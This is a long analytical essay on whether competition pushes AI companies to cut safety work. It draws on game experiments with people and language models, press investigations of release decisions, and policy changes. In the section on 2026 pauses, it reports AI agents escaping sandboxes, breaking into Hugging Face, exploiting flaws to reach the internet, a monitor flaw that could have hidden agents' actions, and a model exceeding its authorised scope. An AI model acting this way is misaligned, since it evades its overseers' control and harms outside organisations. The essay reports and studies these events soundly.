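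The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is not significant if the model omits the first-round choice. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe, the full model's combined coefficients instead link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler model, which assumes that a lead has the same effect whatever the players did last, also gives a small positive coefficient (0.106, or 0.065 with the first-round choice included), but neither figure is significant. These results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe moves themselves put a player ahead. The first-round choice predicts later play only marginally in the full model. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these links as cause and effect.

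A more basic limitation is that every volunteer had a rival and played for the same prize. Without a group that played alone, or for a smaller prize, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

It also leaves out the people a company might take care to protect. A setback cost the unsafe player money and harmed nobody else, whereas the decision rule set out earlier is mainly about harm to others. Volunteers might have been more careful if a setback had also harmed a bystander, or less careful if it had harmed only the bystander. A volunteer with twenty minutes to spare is also very different from a company board, which has investors to satisfy and a reputation to protect, and can take legal advice before it decides.

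### Language models in the same game

A month later, in August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported giving the same game to AI language models. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The team first recalculated the main human results from the original data and matched the published coefficients to within 0.002, which confirms the calculation but adds no new volunteers. It also tried to predict volunteers' choices from the state of the race, including the opponent's last move, and did only slightly better than guessing (54 percent against 50).

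The main comparison covers seven models available over the internet: two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. The paper's title describes them as frontier models, but the OpenAI and Google ones are small or fast versions. Each model played against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent, and people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

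The models also differed in how they responded to risk. This table shows the percentage of Unsafe choices for the volunteers and for the five models with a published breakdown. Each model's figures are based on only ten races per risk level, and the volunteers' figures exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | Volunteers | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
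|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and almost never at high risk. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human averages, but its sequences of moves differed from those of the volunteers. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, the volunteers showed all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95 percent of its games.

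A model can give a valid answer every round without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could recall the rules and keep track of the race. They considered this check necessary before interpreting its choices as strategic. The model recalled rules correctly 97 percent of the time and looked up one-round payoffs perfectly. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, updated it after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. The human volunteers, by contrast, had to pass a comprehension test before they could play.

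However, the audited model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that is not one of the seven. Its failures make the worry reasonable, but they don't show how well Claude Opus 5 or the Gemini models followed the race.

The wording of the game also affected the model's choices. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game with different background stories. Six of the stories changed the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, although the rules were the same throughout. The model also failed the comprehension check for this test.

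Instructions about character had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues gave the models six descriptions of a company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The volunteers' measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to their Unsafe play. If a company let a model make decisions of this kind, a sentence in the model's instructions could affect them more than the size of the risk.

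Races with three to five players don't settle the theoretical dispute about the effect of the number of rivals. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 84 to 87 percent. Adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

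### Playing governments and companies

Role-play gives up this control for a richer setting. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presented a game in which people act out how AI might develop. It was meant to teach the players and to find critical decision points and gaps in research. A later version, the workshop *Intelligence Rising* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, is for present and future decision-makers. Some play elected officials of major states and their AI advisers, and others play the chief executives of leading technology firms and their teams. They try to act as these people might over the coming decades, and then deal with the consequences.

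In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 of these games, played over four years. They concluded, among other things, that races are destabilising and that corporate and national interests are hard to align. They also consider international cooperation crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

These lessons come from the facilitators' experience overseeing the games, not from a controlled comparison with games played under weaker competition. CSER describes the workshop as a way to experience the tensions of a highly competitive environment, so the pressure to race is part of the design. The stakes are also imaginary. Teams lose nothing real by causing a catastrophe, which also gives everyone plenty to discuss, and they may have little to do if they hold back a product.

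## How companies have released under competition

Real companies have something to lose, and since 2023 journalists have obtained many of the emails, recordings and documents in which their staff discussed rivals. If competition explains why a company loosened a safeguard, the rival should have moved first, and ideally somebody inside the company gave that move as the reason. Several well-known episodes meet only one of these two conditions, but Google's release of its chatbot Bard meets both.

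### Microsoft and Bing

Microsoft worried about its rivals in AI years before it had a chatbot to sell. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, under the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI". Scott had at first been "highly dismissive" of some of the competitors' work, but he was "very, very worried" after comparing Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its models because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Nadella copied in the chief financial officer and replied that this was "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

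A heavily redacted version of the email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust investigation of Google, Confino reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024). The passages Confino quotes are about computers and staff. They show fear of a rival leading to a large investment, but they are not evidence of whether Microsoft gave up a safeguard.

In the spring of 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in writing that Microsoft's planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, make people think less critically and undermine society's shared stock of facts. The New York Times reported these warnings in April 2023, citing internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. The article, available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, also reports that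 ethics experts at Microsoft asked what data OpenAI had used and got no answer. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not enforce its guidelines consistently. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the training data and that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. Microsoft also said it had limited the first release and built filters against hateful and harmful content.

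In the summer of 2022, Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. That was months before ChatGPT came out, so its success can't explain the decision, although the older rivalry with Google might.

Bing's chatbot behaved strangely within days of its launch in February 2023. In one long conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions, explaining that long exchanges could confuse the model. This was the kind of quick fix that Schillace had assumed in his email. But the limit made the chatbot less useful and did little to address the worries Microsoft's ethics team recorded after the launch that users might come to depend on the chatbot, believe its errors, or take it for a person because it wrote "I" and used emojis.

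### Google's change of mind

Google had similar technology before ChatGPT and held it back. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He didn't think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way in that. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later (O'Brien, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, 2023).

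Caution also suited Google's business, because wrong answers are bad for a search engine. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that ChatGPT was not a serious threat to Google's search business because it was too inaccurate, out of date and expensive to run.

In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, describes what followed, based on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need 100 percent in areas such as child safety, but for fairness, Google's term for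 reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, instead of 99.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told senior research and safety executives to fast-track AI projects. In a recording, Gennai summed up his message as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line". Google also created a review process called the Green Lane, in which it pressed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI technology more quickly. In a presentation that The New York Times reviewed, Google promised to find ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

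One employee who tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably get someone badly hurt or killed. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard. In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

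Gennai disputes this, saying reviewers were not supposed to rule on the launch, because Bard was an experiment. She says she corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks to the list and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, with disclaimers and what it called enhanced guardrails.

This case is unusually informative because Google had previously been cautious. It withheld a similar product in 2020 and publicly defended its caution in November 2022, then changed course within four months of a rival's launch. Employees date the change to the code red. But competition may not be the whole explanation. The technology improved between 2020 and 2023, and ChatGPT's popularity suggested that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. Google's leaders thought people might forgive shortcomings in products it called "experiments",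 according to employees who spoke to Bloomberg. So ChatGPT raised the early-release gain *b*, but it may also have reduced the damage Google expected a faulty chatbot to do to its reputation. Some employees also thought that the company had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

### Cuts to ethics teams

Several technology companies cut or broke up their responsible AI teams in the same months. Bove (2023) collected the cases and the companies' replies in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. The table adds some details from investigations by the New York Times and Bloomberg.

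| Company | What it did | When | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people | September 2022 | Most of them now work directly with product teams |
| Microsoft | Moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, then laid off the rest | October 2022 and March 2023 | Hundreds of employees still work on AI ethics |
| Twitter | Cut its ethical AI team | November 2022 | None (it no longer had an active press team) |
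| Google | Cut at least three people from its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programs | January 2023 | It continues to invest in these teams |
| Amazon | Laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service | March 2023 | None at the time |

Meta, Microsoft and Twitter all began these cuts before ChatGPT came out, so the dates don't fit very well with the claim, often made by critics, that the cuts resulted from the race ChatGPT started. Technology companies were also laying off more than 300,000 people in this period, and Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, dismissed thousands of its employees.

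Competitive pressure is easiest to see at Microsoft. In a leaked recording, executives told the ethics team that Nadella and Scott were pressing the whole company to put OpenAI's technology into products as fast as possible, and that calls to slow down were unwelcome. Microsoft's explanation for moving staff is that it wanted people working on responsible AI inside the product teams. The move may have brought them closer to important decisions or left them reporting to managers with launch dates to meet. The number of people who moved doesn't show which happened.

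### Shorter testing at OpenAI

A year after Altman's remark about Google, OpenAI staff were complaining that the company rushed its safety tests. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and had set up a preparedness team to test for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the new process. Three people told The Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal republished, that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

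A representative of the preparedness team admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that OpenAI would release an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The company promised more time in future.

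OpenAI could still decide against the new version because it had a fallback, so it compressed this testing but didn't defer it. The evaluators and rehearsals cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is little for a company with billions in backing, so OpenAI was short of time rather than money. That makes *b* the important quantity in the decision rule and *c* a minor one. None of the people quoted said that OpenAI chose the date because of a rival, although it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference.

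In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to test o3, a new OpenAI model designed for multi-step reasoning. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, saying that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Many outlets repeated the story, including City AM in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, but they relied on the same investigation and don't independently confirm it.

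| Model | Release | Reported time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for the preparedness evaluations |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days, and sometimes less than a week |

These figures aren't quite comparable, because the week for GPT-4o covers one set of tests that followed weeks of preparation, while the six months for GPT-4 is the longest that its testers had. Still, the difference is large, and extra time can matter. According to Windows Central, one person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. To find them in a week, testers would have to work more than eight times as fast.

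OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is reasonable up to a point. A computer can run a set of questions in hours, while human testers would need weeks, and a modest update to an existing model may need less testing than an entirely new one.

But automation doesn't explain why a company would leave a test out. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, trained further on specialised material such as virology, to find out how much a determined misuser could get from them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at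 OpenAI, praised the commitment but said "the public deserves to know" if the company was not following through, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models and then released later ones, though OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

OpenAI did more of this testing later in 2025. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model with open weights, it trained a version for misuse to see whether it would reach a dangerous level of ability in biology, chemistry or hacking. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method. The review had to fit a short timetable, because OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. For GPT-5, OpenAI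 says that it gave outside testers early versions of the model and had them test for hacking, deception and attempts to evade oversight, among other things.

Google drew a different complaint when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. It published the card about three weeks later. The company said that it had already tested the model for safety and that the first release was experimental, the same word it had used for Bard. By that account, Google postponed only the publication, but until the card came out, the public was using the model and nobody outside the company could check the testing.

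### Why safety staff left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. The team worked to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described safety work done to meet a shipping date as "rushed and not very solid". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and the team's other leader, also resigned that May, and OpenAI spread the team across the company. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to the team's field of work, but sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said the company never delivered this.

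El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a Google researcher, resigned in early 2023, partly over what he called "research censorship". He described the industry's releases as "premature deployment". His dispute with Google began in January 2022, when the company refused to let him publish a paper on the security and privacy weaknesses of large models. Google had already pushed out two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a conflict that also involved a critical paper. Both disputes began before ChatGPT was released, so neither can have been a reaction to it.

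Leike and Saunders, who both saw the work, describe products taking priority over safety, and their accounts are serious evidence. But a company without rivals would also have products to sell and deadlines to meet. Neither man mentions a competitor in the quoted remarks, so the remarks are better evidence that OpenAI rushed than that competition made it rush.

Some observers also found the warnings too abstract. When current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for the freedom to speak about risks, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that the harms from language models over the past year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That was a fair comment on 2024, but the letter also asked companies to lift the confidentiality agreements that stop employees from being more specific.

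### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI made competition a factor in its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives real help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat, and Critical if it might enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

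The new clause lets OpenAI change these requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

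OpenAI's framework considers marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of dangerous requests. If nobody else has such a capable model, a criminal's request succeeds 10 percent of the time. Then a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 20 percent. The criminal can use that model instead and succeed 80 percent of the time, whatever OpenAI does. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 50 percent, it adds little risk and remains more careful than the rival.

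The argument works only while the rival's model stays available. If the rival repairs its model or a regulator forces it off the market, the criminal turns to OpenAI and succeeds 50 percent of the time instead of 10. If several companies adopt the same clause, the least careful one effectively sets the minimum standard for all of them. The clause resembles the strategy in Han and colleagues' model of starting safe and then repeating the rival's last move, because a company that follows it won't start a race to the bottom but may join one.

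The promise of a public announcement is a check only if outsiders know what OpenAI originally required. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High-level safeguards "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would meet it. A company can weaken a vague requirement without visibly changing it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

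The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI now handles it through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside the company thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. If the researcher is right, this difficulty, rather than competition, may have led OpenAI to rely on finding problems after release.

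Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

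This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. It also means that the pledge no longer covers close races, which are the most dangerous in the model. Anthropic's argument may well be correct about what one company can achieve by stopping alone. But any developer that believes itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

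### Ratings and voluntary promises

Most of the evidence about particular releases comes from people who were unhappy enough to speak to a reporter or resign, so it underrepresents employees who thought the testing was fine. Caution sometimes makes the news, as when OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). But when a company quietly delays a launch for another month of tests, the delay usually goes unreported. Further leaks also couldn't show what Google or OpenAI would have done without a rival.

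Rating every company on the same questions avoids the first of these problems. Independent reviewers graded eight developers for the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or lower. The best grades went to companies at the front of the race. This could mean companies further behind take more risks to catch up, or that the leaders have more staff to write and publish safety policies.

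Wang and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere checked in 2025 whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House. On average, the companies met about half of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, despite the complaints about its testing. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it would get no credit.

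Developers seem to have become less open about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no credit for explaining how it acquired its training data, because the company named only broad kinds of source, such as public information on the internet and material from partners and users. Tighter competition might lead companies to reveal less, but the index also changed its questions and its list of companies between the two editions, and a developer facing copyright suits has other reasons to keep quiet about training data.

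## When companies have held back

Several companies have held back while their rivals carried on, mostly in 2026. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it argued that stopping alone achieves little. If that holds in general, companies should rarely hold back on their own. Whether these delays count against the argument depends on how much each company really stopped, what it gave up, and whether it had much choice.

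### Two delays before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released those in stages and published the largest in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was a research project and nobody was selling anything like it, so OpenAI lost little by waiting nine months, and *b* in the decision rule was close to zero.

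Anthropic gave up more in 2022, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. The company held back the first version of its chatbot, Claude, for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT and started the race. Amodei thinks Anthropic could arguably have had ChatGPT's success, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

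Nobody can check how well Claude would have sold if Anthropic had released it earlier. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, which fits the argument against stopping alone. But it did not ruin the company, which the stock market valued at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

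### From Mythos to Astra

The main delays of 2026 differ a good deal in what the companies stopped and why.

| Company and start | What stopped | What continued | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Claude Mythos | Limited access | Until June | Anthropic's own decision, before the summer's incidents |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Smaller-scale training and testing | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The break-in at Hugging Face |
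| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Tests of its own defences | 11 days | A model that reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra | No end date given | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of some newer ones | Smaller-scale research and existing products | At least six weeks for pretraining | No incident, according to Anthropic |

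Amodei wrote on X in October that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article sceptical of the company, quotes the post and notes that he wrote it months afterwards.

OpenAI's pauses followed a failure in July, when the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs and sending requests over a network. The agents escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently expecting to find data there that would help them with the test. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was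 minimal, but he thought a more capable swarm, just as badly out of line with its developer's wishes, could have caused a catastrophe.

In the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other organisations during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's incidents dated from May, and it disclosed them in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

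OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August and restarted its largest planned run ten days later. It used the time to cut its research systems off from the internet more thoroughly and to extend its monitoring. The monitoring needs about 20 percent on top of the computing power the monitored models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian magazine article. It still needs that computing power after the pause. A company with a fixed number of computers, all running monitored models, would have to run those models about 17 percent less to free up enough computing power for the monitoring.

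Despite these measures, a research model exploited a configuration error in September and got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. During this second pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's setup of its own services, and used them to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

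In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

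OpenAI lost days of training, and the work also took engineers away from products. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company finding a fault before release and acting on it, although OpenAI already had strong reasons from the summer to take that fault seriously. In the same week, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google. A company may also limit a launch because it is short of computing power, so a limited launch is weak evidence of restraint.

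### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Under a new rule, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable successors. The rule responds to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement. Research on safety and security is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

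Anthropic is using the extra weeks to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

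Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes a METR finding that gives this some support. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week halt across the whole company would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have the year before.

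But Amodei says in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had also released updated versions of Mythos and of Fable, another of its top models, on 9 November.

Tech Trenches raises a more basic problem, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when pretraining starts. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have got it into serious legal trouble.

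According to the prospectus, the reason was to better protect the model's weights (its parameters) against theft. That is partly a safety measure, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. But the weights are also among the company's most valuable property, so even a company indifferent to everyone else would want to protect them. The work on alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions, is better evidence of a company giving something up for the sake of others.

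### What the delays cost

All three OpenAI delays followed an incident or a failed test, which limits what they can show. In the earlier example of a race, doing the safety work first cost the company 50, while deferring it cost 75 if the fault came to matter. The company therefore defers as long as it puts the probability of trouble below two-thirds. Once its agents have broken into another company, that probability is close to 1, and stopping to repair the fault is cheaper even for a company that cares only about itself. These pauses are welcome, but a company that had been deferring safety work under this rule would pause at the same point.

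Mythos and the November delay are more informative because neither followed a known disaster at Anthropic that forced it to act. In both cases, though, the evidence of what Anthropic sacrificed comes mainly from Anthropic. It has called its recent launch delays "costly" but has not published a figure for how many customers it lost because of them. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's, Brockman and Sam Altman likewise say the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no amount.

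Rivals have shown little sign so far of gaining from the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, but it must have finished most of the work on that model before the pause began. If 11 days without training set OpenAI back at all, the effect would appear in the timing of a later model and would be hard to separate from other causes of delay.

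Investors didn't punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. However, they had fallen the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day because the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes. The rise shows only that any dislike of the delay was too small to outweigh other influences on the share price, not that investors liked the delay.

How much a delay matters depends mainly on how long it is compared with the company's lead, as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. A company that leads by three months can wait six weeks and still be first. OpenAI's two training pauses were short compared with gaps of a few months, and by Amodei's account even the long delay of Mythos used up only part of Anthropic's lead. So companies can sometimes slow down alone. The harder test is whether a company will wait so long that a less careful rival overtakes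 it. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude, during which a rival got ahead, comes closest to that.

### What insiders say about the pressure

The heads of these companies describe their situation much as the modellers do. Amodei wrote in September that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks of AI more acute. His title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that industry insiders had published in July. By pacing, Amodei means that companies would keep improving their models, but slowly enough to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

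In 2023, Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A pause helps in the same way in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But six weeks is about a ninth of a year, the low end of Amodei's estimate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing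 the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on speed as well as safety, and its own safety standard is still far too low.

Some practices have spread in the way Amodei describes. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like its employees have, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. According to thezvi, neither has provided quite that much, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Companies give up more by matching a delay. OpenAI's essay of 30 November called for shared limits but did not announce a new pause to match Anthropic's.

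Altman said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. In the November essay, Altman and Brockman worry more about what others are doing. They say they increasingly make serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They want common standards that keep careful companies from falling behind and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes an agreed level of capability.

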